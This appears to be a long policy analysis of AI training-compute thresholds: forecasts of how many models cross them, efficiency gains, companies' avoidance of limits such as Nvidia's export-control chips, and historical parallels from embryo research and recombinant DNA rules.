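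Suppose developers release 100 models a year and a thorough test costs $500,000 (both figures are invented). Testing every model would cost $50 million. If 20 models exceed a filter at 10^25 operations, testing only those would cost $10 million. If 50 exceed 10^24, lowering the filter to that level would raise the cost to $25 million. A regulator can set a lower value for a filter than for a threshold that triggers heavy duties, because a harmless model above the filter only has to be tested.

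Lawmakers can also combine criteria. Under the American state laws, a company can avoid the heaviest duties by staying below either the compute or the revenue threshold. If exceeding either one triggered those duties, the laws would miss fewer dangerous cases but cover more harmless ones. An index such as Hooker's avoids this choice but can hide a single dangerous ability. If four tests are weighted equally, a model that scores 95 in biology and 40 on the other three averages about 54 and ranks below a model that scores 60 on all four. Comparing specialised models only with one another, as Hooker suggests, would reduce this problem, but a general model can also have one unusually dangerous skill.

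The table compares the options on clarity, timing and cost.

| Test | Clarity | Timing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, once the law defines which operations count | Before training | Low, since developers can use their own records |
| Capability threshold | Depends on a fixed test, scoring method and treatment of uncertainty | Mainly after training | High, since experts must test each model |
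| Developer's spending | High for the largest companies, lower near the limit | Before training | Low to apply, but duties cover the whole company |
| Case-by-case judgement | Low until officials decide | Usually after evidence of capability or use exists | High for each case, so best suited to small numbers |
| Compute filter, then capability test | High for the filter, lower for the test | Filter before training, test afterwards | Depends on how many models exceed the filter |

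The two-stage approach works only if the dangerous models exceed the filter's compute threshold. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. If so, a filter at 10^25 would miss the second model, which would then never be given the capability test.

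## Whether compute thresholds still pick out the intended models

A compute threshold can fail by missing a capable model or by picking out so many unremarkable ones that the regulator has no time for those that matter. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are now open to both errors. More models exceed them each year, including many that are far less capable than the leading ones, while developers have learned to train capable models with less compute. How serious each error is depends on whether a threshold should follow the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability, since the first aim calls for raising it and the second for lowering it.

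### Forecasts of models above the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes those that researchers cite widely, that cost more than $1 million to train, or that have over a million monthly users. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, because models reach the database some months after release. The method has four steps:

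1. Project the total compute that the world will use for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1.
2. Assign 40% of that total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to research experiments.
3. Divide the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.
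4. Draw models at random from each size range until the compute runs out, then count those above the threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times with varying inputs. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
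| More than 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

On the median forecast, developers release 48 new models above the EU's 10^25 threshold in 2028, but only about 15 models that year come within a factor of ten of the largest one, so roughly two-thirds of the new models above the threshold would be far behind the leaders. The threshold will cover too many models if the EU wants only the most advanced ones in its strictest category, but not if it wants to include any model as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023, however common such models become. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. On this forecast, that would roughly halve the number of models above it in 2028.

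The intervals account for uncertainty about the inputs but not for gaps in the data. Because the database leaves out models that are not notable, the median forecasts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest models. Some inputs also have only about six yearly values of historical data. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count within their 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because they built the method using data from the same years. They also warn that their totals are not the number of models the AI Act will cover. For example, some developers will not offer their models in Europe, and companies that modify existing models may have duties of their own.

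Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the size of the largest training run instead of the world's total compute. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. The projection falls to about 10 under pessimistic assumptions about investment and competition, and rises to about 80 under optimistic ones. By 2030 the central projection is 235 models, with 61 in the pessimistic case and 528 in the optimistic one. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they used independent data.

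### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. As of November 2026 it had 33 entries, and the institute had identified another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. The newest entries, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Veo 3, date from about May 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, and a straight line between them gives about 32 for May 2025. The forecast was therefore on course at that point, but the list can't be used to test it for 2026.

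Only two entries, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Eight others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI's summary page lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The page still listed Grok 4 as the largest in September 2026, although Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to track it.

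Many of the estimates are rough. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its test scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels an entry "likely" if it considers the estimate accurate to within a factor of ten. A model with a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations could have taken 3 × 10^24, below the European threshold, or 3 × 10^26, above the Californian one.

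The count also depends on what is treated as a separate model. The list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model similar to GPT-4o. But in its projection, Epoch AI counts only new main training runs. It therefore counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Coverage is less complete for models further from the frontier. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably exceeded the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them met the database's test of notability.

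### Estimates of efficiency gains

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses some of the models that a regulator concerned with a fixed level of capability wants to cover. Researchers disagree widely about how fast these methods are improving.

The usual estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls is still the one Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it more exactly as a halving every 8.4 months, or a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, notes two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about four a year in 2025, and a study of open-model prices found about three.

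Other methods give very different answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a rate of only 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model has needed to match a capability that an earlier model had already reached. The table shows how long each rate would take to produce a tenfold saving in compute, which is the gap between the American and European thresholds.

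| Estimate | Quantity measured | Yearly improvement | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training efficiency at fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Main training run needed for a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 2.3 years |
| Amodei | A general guess for 2025 | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match an earlier model | 60 times | 7 months |

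The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A company that is catching up can learn from published methods and sometimes from the leading model's own answers, and a count of the newer model's training compute leaves out the compute that went into both. The highest rate is therefore the most relevant to a regulator who wants to know how soon a known danger will appear in smaller models. It is also the least reliable, because it depends on uncertain compute estimates, scores on a single index and a subjective weighting of capability levels.

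*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), co-written by Gundlach, finds that the rate also depends on scale. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain for small models, trained with about 10^16 operations, may have been only 20-fold. The largest part of the measured improvement in big models came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which all leading language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute.

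If progress comes mainly from occasional changes of design, a formula that lowers a threshold at a steady yearly rate will lower it too fast in most years and far too slowly in a few. The rate may also be wrong for models of a particular size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct check of how much models improved on a fixed compute budget, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on the study's capability scale.

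### GPT-5 and the best models of 2025

Until recently, an outsider could assume that a developer's next flagship model would use more training compute than its last. OpenAI probably broke this pattern with GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to reasoning training, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model practises solving problems step by step. Developers had previously used about 100 times more compute on the main training run than on all later training. With the new methods, they could get the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main run.

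In a rough illustration from the same article, the earlier approach costs $200 million for the main run and $2 million for later training. The new methods would give similar results for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total. OpenAI could in principle have applied reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch's researchers think it lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments while under pressure from competitors to release something.

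GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. If GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, those models stayed below about 6.3 × 10^25. The EU's threshold would include most of them, but the American state thresholds of 10^26 would not. For lawmakers who want to cover the most capable models, 10^26 was therefore already too high in 2025, before California's law took effect.

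This evidence is limited because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model, and Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI infers 6.4 × 10^25 operations from the model's test scores, which is below California's threshold. But in the September article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5's training cost to have been only slightly below Grok 4's, which would suggest training compute well above the threshold.

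The researchers also expected the pattern to be temporary. Reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every four months, too fast to continue for much more than a year, and they predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capability index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but the institute's summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so the prediction could not yet be checked publicly.

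### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, follow the leading models closely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

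A short lag does not by itself put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, because some open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, took well over 10^25 operations. The difficulty comes with models small enough to run at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that capabilities at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, partly because open models on personal computers catch up so quickly. Suppose that a powerful home computer can run a model with 30 billion parameters. To reach the European threshold, its developer would need

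10^25 / (6 × 30 × 10^9) ≈ 56 trillion training tokens,

more than three times what Meta used for its much larger model. Such a model will usually be below 10^25, so the threshold catches too little here as well. A user can also remove safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot withdraw it.

These lags were measured on standard tests, which may not show how a model performs on unfamiliar or dangerous tasks. The longer lag in cyber capabilities suggests that the average lag is a poor guide to particular risks. But even seven months is shorter than the year between the reports that American agencies will make to their legislatures.

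### Capability that the count misses

Legal compute totals also omit some of the computation that improves a model's abilities, and they give no extra weight to the kinds that improve them more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o reasoning training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's main training run. Using the same amount of compute for more of the original kind of training would have barely changed the scores.

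Part of the improvement came from computation at use, because o1 works through a problem at length before it answers. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of reasoning training. Reasoning training counts towards a legal threshold at the same rate as any other operation, but computation at use does not count. If a customer lets the same model work for ten times as long, or gives it a web browser and a programming environment, it can do more while its training compute stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, connects a Claude model to such tools.

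Epoch AI estimates that companies' capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A threshold on training compute will catch too few models if developers keep shifting their effort towards use-time computation. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. Ansari suggests that use-time computation could replace 99% of a model's training compute, but that figure is an illustration rather than a result.

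Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes a similar gap. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The EU also generally counts the compute used to produce artificial training data, whereas Biden's executive order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing this data took compute equal to about a quarter of the budget for the main training run. Neither system counted the separate models that developers train to score answers during reinforcement learning.

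According to the article, governments could lower the threshold now and then instead of replacing it if better methods only reduced the compute needed for the main training run. But lowering it cannot correct for a changing mix of training, distillation and use, because nobody knows how much each kind of computation adds to a model's abilities. The authors still see merits in using compute to choose models for scrutiny, partly because they expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in models from the developers that spend the most. One author works for a company that the thresholds cover, but the argument does not obviously favour such companies, since better measurement could bring more of their models under the rules.

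### Nvidia's A800 and H800

So far the models have drifted away from the thresholds because of ordinary technical progress. Companies can also move away from a threshold on purpose. The best-documented case in AI concerns chips. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using two measurements, as its predecessors had used measured performance to limit computer exports in the 1990s. A chip needed a licence if it met both conditions:

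- its processing score was at least 4,800, where the score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Data transfer matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

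A month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a version of the newer H100 adapted in the same way. Both chips kept the originals' processing speed for AI training and were legal to export without a licence.

| Chip | Processing score | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the 2023 rule |
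|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The H800 had more than three times the A100's processing score, yet only the A100 needed a licence. Developers could make up for part of the H800's slower data rate by organising their training so that the chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

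The Commerce Department announced a revised rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-rate condition, so any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also limited performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from combining many small, fast chips. The officials had to change what they measured because lowering the limit on processing speed would have left the A800 and H800 legal as long as the data-rate condition remained. American air quality reviewers made a similar change when they switched to measuring smaller particles.

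Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the new controls began. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it "the very next day". The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, about eighteen months after the revised rule, and this time it cited the chip's memory and data rates.

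Nvidia lowered a quantity that the rule measured without making its chips much less valuable. An AI developer that stopped training early to stay under a compute threshold would usually give up more, because its model would be weaker. It would lose less if it could compensate through distillation or by using more computation when the model runs. Regulators would also find this kind of avoidance harder to notice, because Nvidia had to publish its chips' specifications to sell them, whereas most leading AI developers do not publish their training compute.

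### French firms with 49 employees

Economists look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many firms sit just below a limit, a pattern they call bunching. In "Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution", a 2016 article in the *American Economic Review*, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French labour laws that applied to firms with 50 or more employees. For example, these firms had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs.

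Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, the three economists found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the limit. They compared this with the smooth distribution of sizes their model predicted without the laws, and estimated from the difference that crossing the limit cost a firm the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. The total loss came to 3.4% of France's national output, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the loss arises because productive firms stay smaller than they otherwise would.

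Some firms may have changed only what they reported. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues found in 2022 that the excess of firms at 49 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in the figures firms declared on their tax returns. AI developers could do the same with their compute totals, and Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them. If developers report many training runs just below a threshold, regulators will not be able to tell from the totals alone whether the companies used less compute or left some out of the count.

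We also can't use the French estimate to predict how many AI developers would limit their training compute to stay below a threshold. Most firms can reasonably use longer hours or contractors instead of hiring a fiftieth employee. A company competing to build the best model loses more by stopping training early, and the leading developers would probably exceed 10^25 FLOP whatever the law required. Bunching seems more likely among companies whose models would end up close to the threshold anyway, especially small companies whose compliance costs are large relative to their training costs.

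### Modified models and the one-third rule

Besides stopping training early, a developer can avoid a threshold with four techniques that Ansari cites from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a finished model, and using more computation when the model runs. The first three raise the question of who is responsible when one company trains a model and another changes it. If a modified model never counted as new, a company could heavily retrain somebody else's model and leave the legal duties with the original developer. But if every modified model counted as new, thousands of businesses that make minor adjustments would become providers of general-purpose AI.

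The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 draw the line at one third. A company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be

(3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company that spent 2 × 10^25 operations on retraining Llama would therefore have the duties of a provider, and one that spent 10^24 would not. If the company cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

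The rule prevents the most obvious form of avoidance, but like the main threshold, it counts all operations equally. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, this took about a fifth as much compute as V3's main training run. If another company had done the same work, it would have stayed below the one-third limit. OpenAI's conversion of GPT-4o into o1 would have been further below the limit, since it took less than a tenth of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls the fraction an indicative criterion, which leaves some room to treat such cases differently. It expected few modifications to exceed the limit at first.

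### The record of avoidance in AI training

There is no publicly documented case of a developer training a model to stay below a legal compute threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn discuss the possibility that developers will train only up to the limit, which they say could leave models more error-prone than if training had continued, but they do not name a company that has done this. GPT-5 is not an example either, since Epoch AI attributes its lower training compute to better methods and commercial pressure.

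The available data would probably not reveal such a case. Epoch AI's list has six models with estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, and Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 for its video generator, Movie Gen. These figures do not show a motive, and the list leaves out most models below the threshold, where bunching would appear. The French economists could distinguish 49 employees from 50, a difference of 2%, but an outsider's estimate of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to hide any cluster at 9 × 10^24. The Commission could look for such a cluster in the technical documentation it can request from providers below the threshold.

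## Whether one relaxation leads to more: embryo research and recombinant DNA

No government appears to have changed a compute threshold already in force, so there is no evidence yet from AI law on whether one relaxation leads to another. Two areas of biology have longer records. Countries that allow research on human embryos have generally kept the 14-day limit for decades, even while loosening other parts of the same laws. In 1976 the United States wrote strict rules for recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources) and started relaxing them less than three years later.

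### The 14-day limit before 2016

The 14-day limit first appeared in official advice in the United States in 1979, when the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the federal health department, accepted embryo research in principle. The Board proposed that scientists keep no embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, by which time an embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting. Federal rules required the Board to approve each project before the government could pay for it. The Board's charter expired before it had approved any projects, as Kheriaty recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, an essay opposing public funding for such work. The approval requirement stayed in place until 1993 and blocked federal funding, so there was no federally funded embryo research for the limit to apply to.

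Britain set up its own committee in 1982, under the philosopher Mary Warnock, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The committee reported in 1984 and also chose 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), gives two reasons for the choice. One was sentience, since an embryo at this stage has no nervous system and so cannot feel pain. The other was individuation, since an embryo can still split into twins until the primitive streak forms, and some people therefore doubt that it is yet a single individual.

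The Warnock committee put the appearance of the primitive streak at about day 15 and wanted research to stop before then. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop, while the British Medical Association favoured 14. The committee denied that an embryo acquires moral status on any particular day. It saw development as a continuous process in which no single stage was decisive, but thought the law needed a precise limit, partly "to allay public anxiety".

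Parliament nearly banned embryo research instead. In February 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to stop it, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later the House voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the limit law. Under the Act, scientists must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

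When Parliament passed the Act, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in culture for more than five or six days. The limit was more than a week beyond that, so it gave opponents a firm stopping point without preventing any experiment scientists could then do. For over 25 years, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted in 2017, there was "no scientific prospect" of passing the limit.

Parliament loosened other rules on embryos in the meantime. In 2001 it added new purposes for which scientists could use embryos, including research into serious diseases. In 2008 it allowed them to create embryos that combined human and animal material, and in 2015 it allowed mitochondrial donation, which uses part of another woman's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. None of these changes moved the 14-day limit, even though legislators reopened the whole Act for the 2008 reform. Still, anyone who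 opposed all embryo research could reasonably see this sequence as a slippery slope.

Another limit in the same law did change. British clinics could store frozen eggs, sperm and embryos for only ten years in most cases, and patients who had frozen eggs when young were running out of time. Parliament extended the maximum to 55 years after a campaign by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity whose *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) describes the change. Both limits were fixed in statute and concerned embryos, but people kept reaching only the storage limit.

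### The limit comes within reach

In 2016, research teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept human embryos alive in culture for nearly 14 days, then destroyed them because of the limit. Calls to extend the limit came at once, including a proposal for 21 days that BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that same week. The following year the Nuffield Council, an independent British body that advises on ethics in biology and medicine, held a workshop on the question. The Council found no strong grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer experiments and did not pursue the matter further.

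In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research replaced its 2006 prohibition with case-by-case review and did not set a new maximum. Under the new guidelines, a specialised committee may consider a longer experiment if national law allows it and the public broadly supports it. The committee has to decide whether the scientific aim justifies the extra time and make sure that researchers use as few embryos as possible.

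Others favoured a longer fixed limit. In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended 28 days. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, called for an extension in its 2024 proposals for reforming the Act, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics mentions in *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026). In 2025 Alejandro De Los Angeles, Nissim Benvenisty and colleagues described in the journal *Nature* how the limit could be extended to 28 days.

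Supporters of a 28-day limit favor that day because scientists can study tissue donated after a miscarriage or an abortion from about day 28, so embryo research would be allowed until this other source becomes available. Between day 14 and day 28, scientists have almost nothing to study, and many call this period the "black box" of human development. The first organs begin to form in these two weeks, and research on this period might help explain miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida, in which the spine does not close properly.

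If this reasoning is right, scientists would have less need to grow embryos past day 28, so demand for a further extension should be weak. That answers Jennifer Lahl's prediction of endless extensions better than a promise to stop would. The answer is incomplete, though, because the Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that access to donated tissue is limited. Laboratories that struggle to obtain it would still have a reason to ask for a longer limit.

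The first extension also faces scientific doubts. Research on days 7 to 14 is only about ten years old, so some critics want to see what it yields before going further. An embryo growing in a dish may not develop as one would in the womb. Scientists can also use embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate parts of early development. In Britain, the 14-day limit does not apply to these models. The Nuffield Council does not expect them ever to replace embryos completely, because researchers have to check them against real embryos.

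No legislature is known to have lengthened a 14-day limit. The Netherlands came closest to providing a test of whether one relaxation leads to another in November 2026, when its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos specifically for research. Until then they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which are too old for studies of the first hours after fertilisation. The new law keeps the maximum at 14 days, as Infobae reports in *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026), although the country's Health Council had recommended doubling it three years earlier.

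Opponents of the Dutch law fear that it will lead to wider interventions on embryos, according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d’embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026). Legislators kept the bans on implanting research embryos, on reproductive cloning and on heritable genetic changes, and a central committee must judge whether each project is justified. As in Britain, they relaxed a rule about which embryos scientists may use but did not change the time limit. The vote's effect on the chances of a 28-day limit will become clear only if somebody proposes one in the Dutch parliament.

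### What the public thinks of 14 days

In 2023, the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a British research programme, brought together about 70 members of the public for about 15 hours each to discuss embryo research. Participants learned about the science and the law before giving their views, and were broadly open to a longer limit. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped oversee the programme, said at the launch of the results that participants had known little about the law beforehand but quickly recognised the issues that concern researchers (Babraham Institute, 2023).

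Seventy people are too few to represent the country, and the organisers had a stake in the answer because an extension would benefit their own field. They recommended asking more people, in more varied settings. The Nuffield Council acted on this in 2026 with a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people, who each spent 25 hours on the subject over four online and two in-person sessions. Separate workshops and interviews involved groups that medical researchers often overlook, and had reached 135 people by February.

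The Summit's design addressed some weaknesses of the earlier dialogue. The polling company Ipsos recruited participants from a panel of 25,000 people that it had built by random sampling, and paid each participant £540, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule*. An independent group checked the materials for balance, and outside evaluators followed the process. Participants listened to fictional conversations set in futures with different rules, including one in which a Christian father and his daughter disagree about embryo research.

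The organisers decided against a vote because they wanted to learn which considerations matter to people and why, so the Summit will not produce a majority for 14 days, 28 days or any other number. By April, the views from the Summit and the workshops rested on similar values, according to the minutes in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026). Members of the oversight group asked whether anyone had recorded how participants' opinions changed. They also wanted the final report to include people who favoured a shorter limit or none.

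The Council planned to publish its conclusions in summer 2026, then moved the date to autumn. By early December it had put the fictional conversations online in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, but neither the final report nor the Summit's findings were known to have appeared. The Council had also said it would set out the options for the government without recommending one, so even the finished report may not settle whether the limit should change.

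A much larger survey gives less support for an extension than the 2023 dialogue did. In February 2026, Ipsos questioned 8,688 people in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy for the Progress Educational Trust. On average, 46% supported using embryos in research and 20% opposed it. The interviewers then asked everyone except the opponents about the 14-day limit. Of these, 51% called it about right and 27% did not know, which leaves at most 22% who could have called it too short. As a share of everyone surveyed, that is no more than

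0.22 × 0.80 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The true figure is probably lower, because the 22% also includes people who thought the limit too long or preferred not to answer. When interviewers asked what might justify moving to 28 days, the most popular reason was finding treatments for congenital diseases (43%). So people may be content with a limit in general and still accept a change for a purpose they value. The dialogue participants had spent hours hearing about such purposes, which could explain much of the difference between the two results.

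### The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976

In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and the group feared that an altered strain might escape and spread. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

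The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level used E. coli K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades. The next required a disabled version of which no more than one cell in 100 million would survive in natural conditions. Researchers could often make up for less of one kind of protection with more of the other.

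NIH also prohibited six types of experiment, including releasing modified organisms into the environment and giving bacteria the genes for powerful toxins. One prohibition set a numerical limit, barring scientists from growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product unless NIH's advisory committee approved an exception for work of direct benefit to society.

NIH gave the reason that escape becomes more likely as the scale increases. A rough calculation shows how volume might matter. Suppose that a dense culture has a billion bacteria per millilitre, that all of it leaks, and that one disabled cell in 100 million survives:

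cells in 10 litres = 10^4 millilitres × 10^9 = 10^13

survivors = 10^13 / 10^8 = 10^5, or 100,000.

A leak from a 1,000-litre industrial tank would leave 10 million surviving organisms. Volume is therefore a sensible proxy for the size of an accident, but this calculation gives no reason to choose 10 litres over 5 or 20.

### Six years of relaxation

The guidelines were mandatory for laboratories that received federal money, and many companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to turn the guidelines into law but passed none. NIH could therefore amend the guidelines itself after consulting its advisory committee and the public, and it did so repeatedly.

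| Date | Main change | Evidence or argument cited |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | First guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and six prohibitions | Expert judgement, with few experiments on the actual risks |
| January 1979 | Lower containment for many experiments, exemptions for others, a procedure for exceptions to the prohibitions | Expert workshops in 1977 and 1978; evidence that cells exchange and rejoin DNA naturally |
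| January 1980 | Most work with E. coli K-12 allowed in P1 laboratories | Direct tests on animals, published in 1979 |
| April 1982 | Prohibitions replaced by case-by-case review | The earlier evidence and several more years without a known accident |

At the first workshop, held in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections reviewed what a bacterium needs to cause an epidemic, including the ability to settle in the gut, resist the body's defences and spread between people. E. coli K-12 had lost much of this ability during its long use in laboratories, and adding a single foreign gene was very unlikely to restore all of it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the more cautious scientists and developed the best-known disabled strain, also concluded in 1977 that most such work with K-12 posed no danger to people.

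Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then led an experiment designed to infect mice if the fears were justified. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, and put its DNA into E. coli under the strictest containment. Mice that were fed or injected with the living bacteria did not become infected. The combined DNA sometimes caused infection when injected outside living bacteria, but far less readily than the virus itself.

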